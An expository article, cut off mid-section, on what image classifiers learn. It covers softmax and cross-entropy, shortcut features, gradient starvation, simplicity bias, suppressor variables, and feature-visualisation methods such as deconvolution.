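# What image classifiers use to tell categories apart: the evidence from visualising their features

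## Classifiers, features and the claim to be tested

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as car, jaguar or tennis ball. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Convolutional networks became the dominant kind after 2012, when AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) reported those figures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and wrote that there was still little insight into how such networks worked.

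With older methods, an engineer designed the features by hand, from colours or detected edges, and could list them. A convolutional network forms its own features from raw pixels during training, so anyone who wants to know what they are has to investigate afterwards. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* opens with this contrast. Researchers have investigated largely by making pictures of what activates particular parts of a network. Many of these pictures contain wheels, windows or dogs' faces. One possible explanation is that the network learns the traits that separate categories, because training rewards it only for telling them apart, and that the pictures show those traits.

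### From pixels to a class

Zeiler and Fergus built a network closely related to AlexNet. A photograph of a car, for example, enters it as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters. Each is a 7-by-7 grid of weights that slides across the picture two pixels at a time. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The layer then sets negative sums to zero, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and evens out the contrast. This produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers, one per filter, each recording where in the picture a certain pattern appeared and how strongly.

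Such a map is called a channel. A unit is either a channel or a single neuron within one, and its activation is the number it produces. Four more convolutional layers follow, each taking the maps from the layer below as input, so a later unit can respond to wheels by combining curved edges, spokes and dark rubber. By the end of the fifth layer, the image of the car is represented by 9,216 numbers. Two further layers combine these numbers, with every unit taking input from all the units in the layer below.

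A feature is a property of the picture that a unit responds to, such as a round dark rim. Features and units need not match one to one. A weighted combination of several units, called a direction, can represent a feature just as well, and some units respond to several unrelated things.

The last step turns activations into a verdict. Each class $j$ gets a raw score, its logit $o_j$:

$$o_j = \mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b_j$$

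Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a list of weights belonging to class $j$, one for each activation, and $b_j$ is a constant. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight and adds everything up. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{q}\exp(o_k)}$$

The symbol $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, $q$ is the number of classes, $k$ runs through all of them, and $\exp(o)$ is the number $e$ (about 2.718) raised to the power $o$. Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 2.2 for car, 1.0 for lorry and 0.3 for boat. The numbers come from a worked example in the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, where the classes are animals. The exponentials are 9.03, 2.72 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.21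 and 0.10. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. A feature that raises the car and lorry logits equally, as a wheel might, therefore does not help to choose between the two.

Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = -\log \hat{y}_t$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one photograph, $t$ is its true class and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the photograph does show a car, the loss is 0.37. If it shows a boat, the loss is about 2.3, and it grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. An algorithm then nudges the weights in every layer in whatever direction lowers the loss. For the car photograph the nudge raises the car's logit in proportion to the missing 0.31 of probability, and lowers the logits of lorry and boat in proportion to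 the 0.21 and 0.10 that they wrongly hold. Zeiler and Fergus did this with 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes, 128 at a time, for 70 passes through the collection, which took about twelve days on one graphics card. At no point did the loss contain a term for how well the network could describe a car.

### Naming a jaguar and drawing one

That omission makes the training discriminative. *A Tale of Three Probabilistic Families* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2018) defines a discriminative model as one that specifies the probability of the class label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the picture and $y$ is the label. A generative model specifies the probability of the pictures themselves, either $p(x)$, how probable a given picture is overall, or $p(x \mid y)$, how probable it is among pictures of one class, such as jaguars. The discriminative model requires much less computation.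 To turn scores into probabilities, a classifier sums over its list of classes, at most a thousand terms for ImageNet, whereas a model of pictures would have to sum over every possible picture, which nobody can calculate exactly.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) doubted the common view that a classifier may need only the features that set a category apart. They illustrated this view with a jaguar. A model that draws a jaguar must put four legs in roughly the right place, but a model that only names the animal may need just the spots, since plenty of other animals have four legs and few have that coat. Their doubt came from their synthesised images, which suggested that a classifier's weights also record something of the legs.

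In the jaguar example, the loss permits a network to rely on spots alone, but it doesn't prevent the network from learning the legs too. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) give some evidence in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that the choice of objective matters in practice. They trained generative models of each class and assigned each picture to the class under which it was most probable. One of their tests was Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. On each method's worst combination of bird and background, ordinary discriminative training got 32.2% right and the generative classifier 79.4%. Their explanation is that a discriminative network can fit most of the training pictures from the background, after which the loss on those pictures is nearly flat and gives the network little pressure to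 learn the bird. A generative model has to model the whole picture, including the bird.

The comparison set diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, against standard convolutional classifiers, so it doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the model design. On a benchmark of online comments, the generative approach had lower ordinary accuracy than the discriminative baseline (79.8% against 90.6%). Still, the gap on Waterbirds is large and in the direction expected from the jaguar argument.

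### Separating, represented, used

Zeiler and Fergus's method runs the network's operations in reverse to project one unit's activation back on to the pixels that caused it. They inferred from the network's discriminative training that these projections "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative". In one case, the image patches that most strongly activated a fifth-layer unit looked to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects.

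The claim that a network uses wheels to tell cars from boats combines three statements that can be true or false separately. The first is that wheels distinguish cars from boats in the labelled photographs, which would hold even if nobody ever trained a network on them. The second is that the network represents wheels, meaning that some unit, or some direction across units, responds when a wheel is present. The third is that the network's decisions depend on wheels, so that changing the wheel while leaving the rest of the picture alone changes the score for "car".

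A feature can separate the classes perfectly and still be poorly represented in the network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made artificial images of single shapes, using ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and controlled which of these properties predicted the label. To measure what a network represented, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. When shape and colour both predicted the label without error, the probe recovered colour from AlexNet almost perfectly but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than from an untrained network. Networks trained to classify by one property also kept some information about the other two, even when those were unrelated to the label, though less than an untrained network did. Properties in real photographs rarely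 agree so exactly, but the experiment shows that whether a feature separates the classes does not determine whether the network represents it.

A network can also contain information that does not affect its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. The network takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three hidden units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the middle unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe would find $i+j$ in the first unit every time, but deleting that unit would not change the output.

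Something similar happens in networks of realistic size. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that cuts the picture into patches. They trained it to count black shapes on an empty background. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, yet transplanting those patches' activations from one picture into another did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same transplant could change the answer from 1 to 2. Although this was one model on a toy task, it does mean that a probe's success or failure at reading information from a layer is only weak evidence of whether the network uses that information.

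The case closest to ordinary photographs is less clear-cut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. The network scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to represent the birds despite the low score. It may even have been using them on the original backgrounds. They found that a logit on Waterbirds is roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background, so a network can use the bird to some degree even when a strong background outweighs it. The network had started from ImageNet weights and may have got its knowledge of birds from them, although the team found similar results on other datasets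 without starting from pretrained weights.

Zeiler and Fergus's paper includes an example of this gap. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to lettering on the car. But when they slid a grey square across the picture, the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. This is only one photograph, but anyone who had looked at the strongest feature alone would have misidentified the part that most affected the classification. This is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research mainly on language models, recommends intervening on an extracted feature before treating it as meaningful, for example by removing it to see whether the matching behaviour disappears.

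### A wheel, a road and a watermark

A feature that passes all three tests may still be a shortcut, which separates the classes in the training data but is not part of what the class means. A core feature also separates the classes, but it belongs to the object itself. Researchers more often call a shortcut a "spurious feature", though statisticians reserve "spurious" for correlations that are not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how the field uses the word and found very few papers that relied on the causal definition.

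In a suitable dataset, a wheel, a road, and the watermark of a photographer who shoots mostly cars can all separate cars from everything else, and the training loss does not distinguish between these kinds of evidence. *SpurLens* (2025) offers a working test for doing so. A language model lists things that often appear in pictures of a class. The method then keeps as candidate shortcuts those that can exist without the object and are not part of it, provided that neither almost always accompanies the other. This test rules out the wheel, which is part of the car, but keeps the road and the watermark.

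Yet few people would object equally to the watermark and the road. Bell and Wang give four reasons researchers object to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not rely on it, or it does harm. The first three apply to the watermark, which resembles a case they discuss, in which a network for detecting pneumonia picked up the metal token that technicians place at the edge of a chest X-ray. The road is harder to object to, because most photographs of cars also show a road and people use such context themselves. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) accordingly reserves the word "harmful" for a feature that can trigger the class by itself, as when a picture of an empty road is classified as "car".

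All of these verdicts assume that "car" means a kind of vehicle. If a picture agency wants the same pictures sorted by photographer, the watermark is the core feature and the wheel is the shortcut. If a city wants to count cars in traffic but not those in showrooms, the road becomes part of the class. Even the wheel's status depends on the purpose, because a scrap dealer would count a wreck without wheels as a car, while someone who needs to drive it might not. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which deals with texts rather than photographs, makes the general point that no statistic computed from the inputs, the features and the labels can settle whether a feature is spurious, so someone has to specify what the label is for.

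The first question about a trained classifier is how much of the object it learns. It might learn only the traits that separate a class from its rivals, such as the jaguar's spots, or much of the whole animal, including the legs. The second question is whether those traits are concepts that people would recognise or accidents of the dataset. Yosinski and colleagues found units for wheels and faces, but also features that matched no natural part. They thought this might mean that networks divide up the world differently from people. The two questions are separate, because a network could rely on a few traits that people could easily name or on many that have no name.

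## The mathematical argument: which features lower the training loss

A feature helps a classifier to the extent that it is more common in one class than in another. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a picture given its class into the probability of the class given the picture, makes this exact. If a picture $x$ might show a car or a dog, then

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{car}\mid x)}{p(\text{dog}\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p(x\mid\text{car})}{p(x\mid\text{dog})}+\ln\frac{p(\text{car})}{p(\text{dog})}$$

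The left side is the log-odds of car against dog, which is zero when the two are equally probable and positive when car is more probable. The first term on the right, the log-likelihood ratio, compares the picture's probability among car photographs with its probability among dog photographs. The last term, the prior, depends only on how many photographs of each class the training set contains. Bayes' rule also includes $p(x)$, the overall probability of the picture, but it cancels because it is the same for both classes. A classifier can therefore get the odds right without modelling which pictures are likely.

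The softmax gives the classifier's own log-odds in a simple form. Dividing the predicted probability of car by that of dog removes the sum in the denominator and leaves a difference between two logits:

$$\ln\frac{\hat y_{\text{car}}}{\hat y_{\text{dog}}}=o_{\text{car}}-o_{\text{dog}}=(\mathbf{w}_{\text{car}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{dog}})^{\top}\mathbf{h}+(b_{\text{car}}-b_{\text{dog}})$$

Wu and colleagues also write the two-class case as a weighted sum of features plus a constant. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so training moves this sum towards the log-likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds.

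### Wheels, roads and the list of classes

As an invented example, suppose wheels are visible in 95% of car photographs, 95% of bus photographs and 2% of dog photographs. Suppose also that cues are independent within each class, so seeing a wheel in a car photograph does not change the chance of seeing a road there. The log-likelihood ratio between two classes is then a sum with one term per cue. A visible wheel adds ln(0.95/0.02) ≈ 3.86 to the ratio for car over dog, but ln(0.95/0.95) = 0 to the ratio for car over bus.

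If a road appears in 70% of car photographs and 10% of dog photographs, seeing one adds ln(7), or about 1.95, to the log-odds of car over dog. When the training set has as many cars as dogs, a photograph with both wheels and a road has log-odds of 5.81, which is a 99.7% probability of car. With ten dogs for every car, the prior subtracts 2.30 and the probability falls to 97%. The absence of visible wheels adds ln(0.05/0.98), or −2.98. A unit that is 1 when a wheel is visible and 0 otherwise therefore needs a weight for car that is 3.86 + 2.98 = 6.84 higher than its weight for dog, though its weights for car and bus can be equal.

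The usefulness of detecting wheels therefore depends on which classes the classifier has to tell apart. A classifier that only had to tell cars from buses would gain nothing from detecting wheels unless another class, such as dogs, were added to the list. Similarly, a jaguar's spots might be enough to identify it, but its legs also help separate it from a boat, though not from a lion. In a list as long as ImageNet's, nearly every visible part of a jaguar separates it from some other class. So the argument that classifiers learn features that separate classes doesn't by itself predict that they will learn only a few striking traits.

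The loss does not favour the object over its surroundings, because the road's 1.95 is added to the sum in the same way as the wheel's 3.86. If roads appeared in 98% of car photographs and 1% of dog photographs, a road would add 4.58 and be stronger evidence than a wheel.

Real cues are rarely independent. If hubcaps are visible exactly when tyres are, seeing both is no better evidence than seeing one. The classifier could put all 6.84 on tyres, all of it on hubcaps, or half on each, and make the same predictions on such photographs. The loss is then the same in each case, so which cues the classifier uses depends on how training proceeds.

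### Why learning slows once one feature works

Learning to use the road lowers the loss less if the classifier already uses wheels. With equal numbers of cars and dogs and the percentages above, a classifier that uses nothing in the picture has an average loss of 0.693. The lowest possible loss is 0.488 using only the road, 0.149 using only wheels, and 0.117 using both. Learning to use the road therefore lowers the loss by about 0.2 if it comes first, but only by about 0.03 after wheels.

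The same effect appears in the individual training steps. Substituting the softmax into the cross-entropy loss gives $\ell=-o_t+\ln\sum_k\exp(o_k)$, where $t$ is the true class. Differentiating this by the weights of class $j$ in the last layer gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf{w}_j}=(\hat y_j-y_j)\,\mathbf{h}$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Each weight changes in proportion to the error in the predicted probability times the activation that the weight multiplies. Take a car photograph to which the classifier gives a 0.69 probability of car, and let the wheel unit have an activation of 2. The gradient is then (0.69 − 1) × 2 = −0.62, and the training algorithm raises the weight. Once the predicted probability has reached 0.99, the gradient is −0.02. A road unit active in the same photograph has the same error factor, so its weight almost stops changing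 too, even if the classifier has so far made little use of the road.

Models trained to match the distribution of real images behave differently from classifiers. For one family of these models, Wu and colleagues give the gradient for a feature as its average in real images minus its average in images the model produces. The gradient for a wheel feature therefore stays large as long as the model's images have too few wheels, even if the model could already tell cars from dogs.

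Learning slows in earlier layers too. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) proves that an example's gradient with respect to all the weights shrinks to zero as its predicted probabilities approach the correct ones, provided the network's sensitivity to its weights stays bounded. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) analyses this effect in an idealised network with one part for core features and another for a shortcut. On examples that the shortcut classifies correctly and confidently, the gradients of both parts shrink by the same factor. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class, and a dataset may have very few of those.

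*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this slowdown gradient starvation. It showed that, for a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, the more frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the theory and illustrated it by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes by a narrow gap, and the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

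Their formal definition compares fully trained networks. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)}<0$$

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two classes and two features when feature 1 is the stronger and the training examples mix the two slightly. The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights. In it a "feature" is also a direction in a matrix computed from the network and the data, which need not correspond to anything like a wheel.

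Pezeshki and colleagues used the theory to develop a remedy, replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. This keeps the classifier from becoming very confident based on one feature, so the errors stay large enough for it to learn others. With the penalty, the network learned the curved boundary even for the separated crescents. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful, because a weak feature may be a coincidence of the training set that the network is better off not learning.

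### Simple features before informative ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a classifier can rely on a feature with a smaller likelihood ratio if that feature is simpler. They measured simplicity by the shape of the boundary between the classes. A feature is simplest if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate along it in bands, so that a classifier needs several thresholds. In their example of telling white swans from bears, colour alone gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears, while shape is more reliable but harder to compute.

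In their best-known test, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these images. When the researchers shuffled the photographs among the images, the networks' logits hardly changed, but when they shuffled the digits, performance fell to chance. One of the same networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

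Another experiment tested whether networks would rely on a simple feature even when complex ones were more predictive. The simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Small fully connected networks trained on only the complex features classified every test example correctly. Networks trained with the simple feature added scored about 95%, and shuffling that feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Neither combining the outputs of several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs removed this bias toward the simple feature.

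Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature and one feature with three bands. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the banded one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example classified correctly by a sufficient margin, so the bias isn't limited to softmax and cross-entropy.

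"Simple" is harder to define for a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier work relied on partly artificial images because it had no general definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. One concerns frequency. Networks often learn the smooth, slowly varying part of a function before the rapidly varying part. None of these notions ranks wheels, windows and roads, so the theory cannot predict which of them a network will learn first.

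The bias also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that, in networks without nonlinearities, ordinary gradient descent from small initial weights learns the components of the solution one at a time, strongest first. An idealised relative of the newer optimiser Muon learns them all at the same speed and loses this kind of simplicity bias. The paper does not present this as a clear improvement, and cites a suggestion that faster learning may make a network rely more on spurious features.

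Even the result of the test with digits and photographs is less absolute than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the test using a method based on spectral decomposition, which splits a matrix into components and ranks them by size. When the method treated the top-ranked components as the important features, networks did use the photographs. This shows that the extreme result is not a fixed property of neural networks, though it does not contradict the original finding about standard training.

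### What counterexamples and more data change

Recent theory gives a better idea of when the easier feature wins outright. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns a shortcut faster than a core feature early in training:

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the shortcut agrees in 95% of examples, it only has to be about 11% stronger than the core feature to get ahead, but at 75% it has to be twice as strong. The proof, like that of Pezeshki and colleagues, assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, and it covers only the start of training.

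*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) drops the linear approximation and follows a two-layer network through training. Each input is a list of values that are either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values match, so neither is informative alone. A third value, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The paper proves that if $\lambda$ is small enough, with longer inputs requiring a smaller $\lambda$, the network ends up right on almost every example where the shortcut equals the label and wrong on almost every example where it does not. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

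In the proof, the network learns the shortcut first because a single informative value gives a useful gradient from the first steps, whereas the true rule requires a neuron that already responds to two values in the right combination. The weights for both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut starts with a large lead. Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, the gradient that would have built up the true rule becomes exponentially small.

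When counterexamples are more common, the outcome changes. In simulations with larger values of $\lambda$, some neurons began to pick up the true rule after about 500 steps, and the network could then classify both kinds of example correctly. Different neurons carried the shortcut and the true rule, and the shortcut never disappeared. A simplified model in the same paper suggests why. Without the true rule, the network's confidence in the shortcut settles at

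$$\gamma^{*}=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is exactly the shortcut's log-likelihood ratio. If the shortcut fails in one example out of five, this is ln(4), or about 1.39. The network then gives the true class a probability of only 0.2 on each counterexample, so the error there stays at 0.8 and continues to push the weights towards the true rule.

According to the theorem, a network should not learn the bird if the background matches it in every training picture. Kirichenko and colleagues' network learned to represent birds under that condition, but it had started from pretrained weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem is about a small network that starts from random weights, so it is a poor guide to a pretrained one.

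The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a candidate solution $p$ is

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the solution, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, and a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 2,500 examples, and shape is cheaper beyond that.

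They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. In a second series of tests, a column of pixels at the edge held one of many watermark patterns, which predicted the label well but took a lot of data to learn. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in the first series and from shape to watermarks in the second. The dataset sizes at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted.

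The match is impressive, but the test is less independent than it may seem. Marty and colleagues estimated how much information it takes to describe a solution from how many examples a network needed to learn that feature alone. They therefore used how networks behave with single features to predict how they behave with competing ones, rather than using a separate measure of simplicity. They also acknowledge that features in real tasks overlap and are only partly predictive. Still, the second series shows that more data does not necessarily lead a classifier to the features people use, since it favours whichever feature best predicts the label, in this case a watermark.

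### A weight on something that does not separate

It would be natural to find the separating features by looking for large weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed with a tiny example why this can fail. Two sensors record a brain. The first measures the signal of interest $s$ together with a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second measures only the disturbance:

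$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The best linear classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, which leaves exactly $s$. Its weights, (1, −1), are equal in magnitude, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the class.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) mentions that in photographs, parts of the background that show the lighting could play this role. For example, a classifier might have to tell white cars from grey ones. The brightness of the bodywork depends on both the paint and the light, and the brightness of the pavement depends on the light. A good classifier would subtract some of the pavement's brightness from that of the bodywork, even if pavements are equally bright in both classes.

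The earlier rule that equally common cues cancel assumed that cues are independent within each class. It does not apply here because the two readings share the same disturbance. The probability of $x_2$ alone is the same in both classes, but the probability of the pair depends on the class through the difference $x_1-x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues also showed how to recover the location of the signal. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and each has a variance of 1, then $x_1$ has a variance of 2, $x_2$ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives

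$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

They call the weights a filter and the result a pattern. Up to a scale factor, each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one input and the classifier's output. Here the pattern is nonzero only for the first sensor, which is the only one that carries the signal.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of their examples, the first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second input twice the weight of the first. Weights are proportional to patterns only when the inputs are uncorrelated with one another. The activations in a classifier's last hidden layer are probably correlated, since wheels, windows and roads tend to appear together.

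The weights still describe the classifier's calculation accurately, since changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the score. This dependence does not show that $x_2$ is a trait of the class, however. Patterns can mislead in the opposite direction, because they show which inputs contain the signal, whether or not the classifier uses them. A third sensor could measure $s$ perfectly but have a weight of zero. Its covariance with the output would be 1, so the pattern would mark it as strongly as the first sensor, although the classifier does not use it.

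Haufe and colleagues warn that nonlinear models have the same problem, but their formula doesn't apply directly to those models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) approximates a nonlinear classifier with a linear one around a single input, then converts the linear classifier's weights into a pattern. On a benchmark where the true location of the signal is known, this method marked fewer suppressors as important than other methods did. A marked suppressor is a false positive if the aim is to find the signal, but it may be correct if the aim is to learn what would change the classifier's answer.

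### What a single logit leaves open

Reading the weights or the score of one class raises a further difficulty, which comes from the softmax. The probabilities stay the same not only when every logit rises by one fixed number, but also when the added amount varies from picture to picture. For any function $g(x)$,

$$\frac{\exp(o_j+g(x))}{\sum_k\exp(o_k+g(x))}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\exp(o_j)}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k\exp(o_k)}=\hat y_j$$

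Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single logit need not reflect what a classifier uses to discriminate. Many methods for explaining classifiers compute this gradient with respect to the pixels to measure how much a small change to each pixel would raise the logit. Suppose we add the same function to every logit, one that rises with the brightness of the sky. The gradient for every class, including "car", now has large values all over the sky, but the classifier's probabilities, loss and accuracy do not change.

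This raises the question of why such gradients so often look sensible in practice. Their hypothesis starts from Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common, logits of the form

$$o_j(x)=\ln p(x\mid j)+g(x)$$

give the correct class probabilities whatever $g$ is. With $g$ constant, each logit would be a model of what pictures of its class look like, up to a constant. Nothing in the loss requires this, but a network might come close to it by accident, and its gradients would then resemble the objects. To test the idea, they trained networks on small photographs from 100 classes and added a term that brought this implicit model of images closer to the real data. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, and moving the implicit model away from the data had the opposite effect. With the added term, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, so clearer gradients did not go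 with better discrimination.

The result undermines explanations that rest on one logit alone, including pictures that seem to show, from a single class score, the traits that set the class apart. Comparisons between logits still hold, because $g$ cancels in the difference between the car logit and the dog logit, just as the wheel cancels between car and bus. Probabilities and the loss are also unaffected, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the effect of deleting pixels by the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit. The argument doesn't apply to units in the middle of the network, because the softmax acts only on the final scores.

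Ordinary training also leaves less freedom than the formula allows. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) describes the softmax as giving the weights just before it a translation symmetry, so adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the loss unchanged. Plain gradient descent never makes such a shift, because the errors $\hat y_j-y_j$ in the last-layer gradient add up to zero over the classes, which keeps the sum of the class weight vectors fixed. With 1,000 classes and random initial weights, the average weight vector starts about a thirtieth as long as a typical one, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it further. The average logit therefore varies little from picture to picture, and the logit for "car" is close to a comparison between cars and the average of all the classes. A wheel can raise the "car" logit considerably, since most ImageNet classes have no wheels.

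## Images made or selected to excite a unit or a class

Researchers can find out what raises a unit's activation or a class's score by searching for photographs that raise it or by constructing an image that does. Such photographs are easy to find but hard to interpret. If nine photographs that excite the same unit all show a car on a road under a blue sky, the unit might be responding to the car, the road or the sky. Zeiler and Fergus therefore devised a way to mark which pattern in each photograph produced the activation.

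### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Deconvolution runs the network's operations in reverse. A photograph first goes through the classifier as usual. The researcher then picks one activation, sets every other activation in that layer to zero, and sends the result back towards the input, in three steps per layer.

The first step is unpooling. On the way up, the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and loses its position, so the method has to record that position. If a neighbourhood held 1, 5, 0 and 2, the network passed on the 5. Unpooling puts the value coming back down where the 5 was and fills the other three places with zeros. Rectification then sets negative values to zero, because the network's own activations are never negative. Finally, filtering applies the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the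 positions that fed into it. The result at the bottom looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that deconvolution is nearly the same as computing the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels. The two methods differ only in the rectification step. Deconvolution discards negative signals as it passes them back towards the pixels, so patterns that count against a unit tend to disappear from its picture.

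Zeiler and Fergus took a random sample of channels and applied the method to each channel's nine strongest activations across photographs that the network had not trained on. Second-layer channels responded to corners and coloured edges. Third-layer channels responded to text and to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had channels that responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some fifth-layer channels responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, or dogs in many poses.

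In the pictures for one channel that responded to dog faces, the eyes and noses stood out more than in the photographs, and Zeiler and Fergus described them as discriminative parts. This fits the argument that a feature's usefulness depends on the list of classes, since eyes and noses separate dogs from cars, though not one breed from another. But the pictures show only what excited the channel, which may not be what the classification depended on. In the same network, lettering on a car excited the strongest channel, but the classification depended more on the wheel.

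Deconvolution was most useful for the channel that responded to background grass, because someone who saw only its nine photographs could easily have looked for something the foreground objects had in common.

The nine images that activate a channel most strongly may also not show everything it responds to. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays a network's activations live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. The nine photographs that most strongly activated one channel all suggested that it detected dogs' faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. None of the nine contained flowers, so deconvolving them could not have revealed this.

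### Constructing an image from a score

Simonyan and colleagues also did without the photograph. They used a technique from 2009, activation maximisation, and applied it to the classes of ImageNet. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to suit the pictures. In activation maximisation, the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the picture. It looks for

$$\arg\max_x\; o_c(x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert_2^2$$

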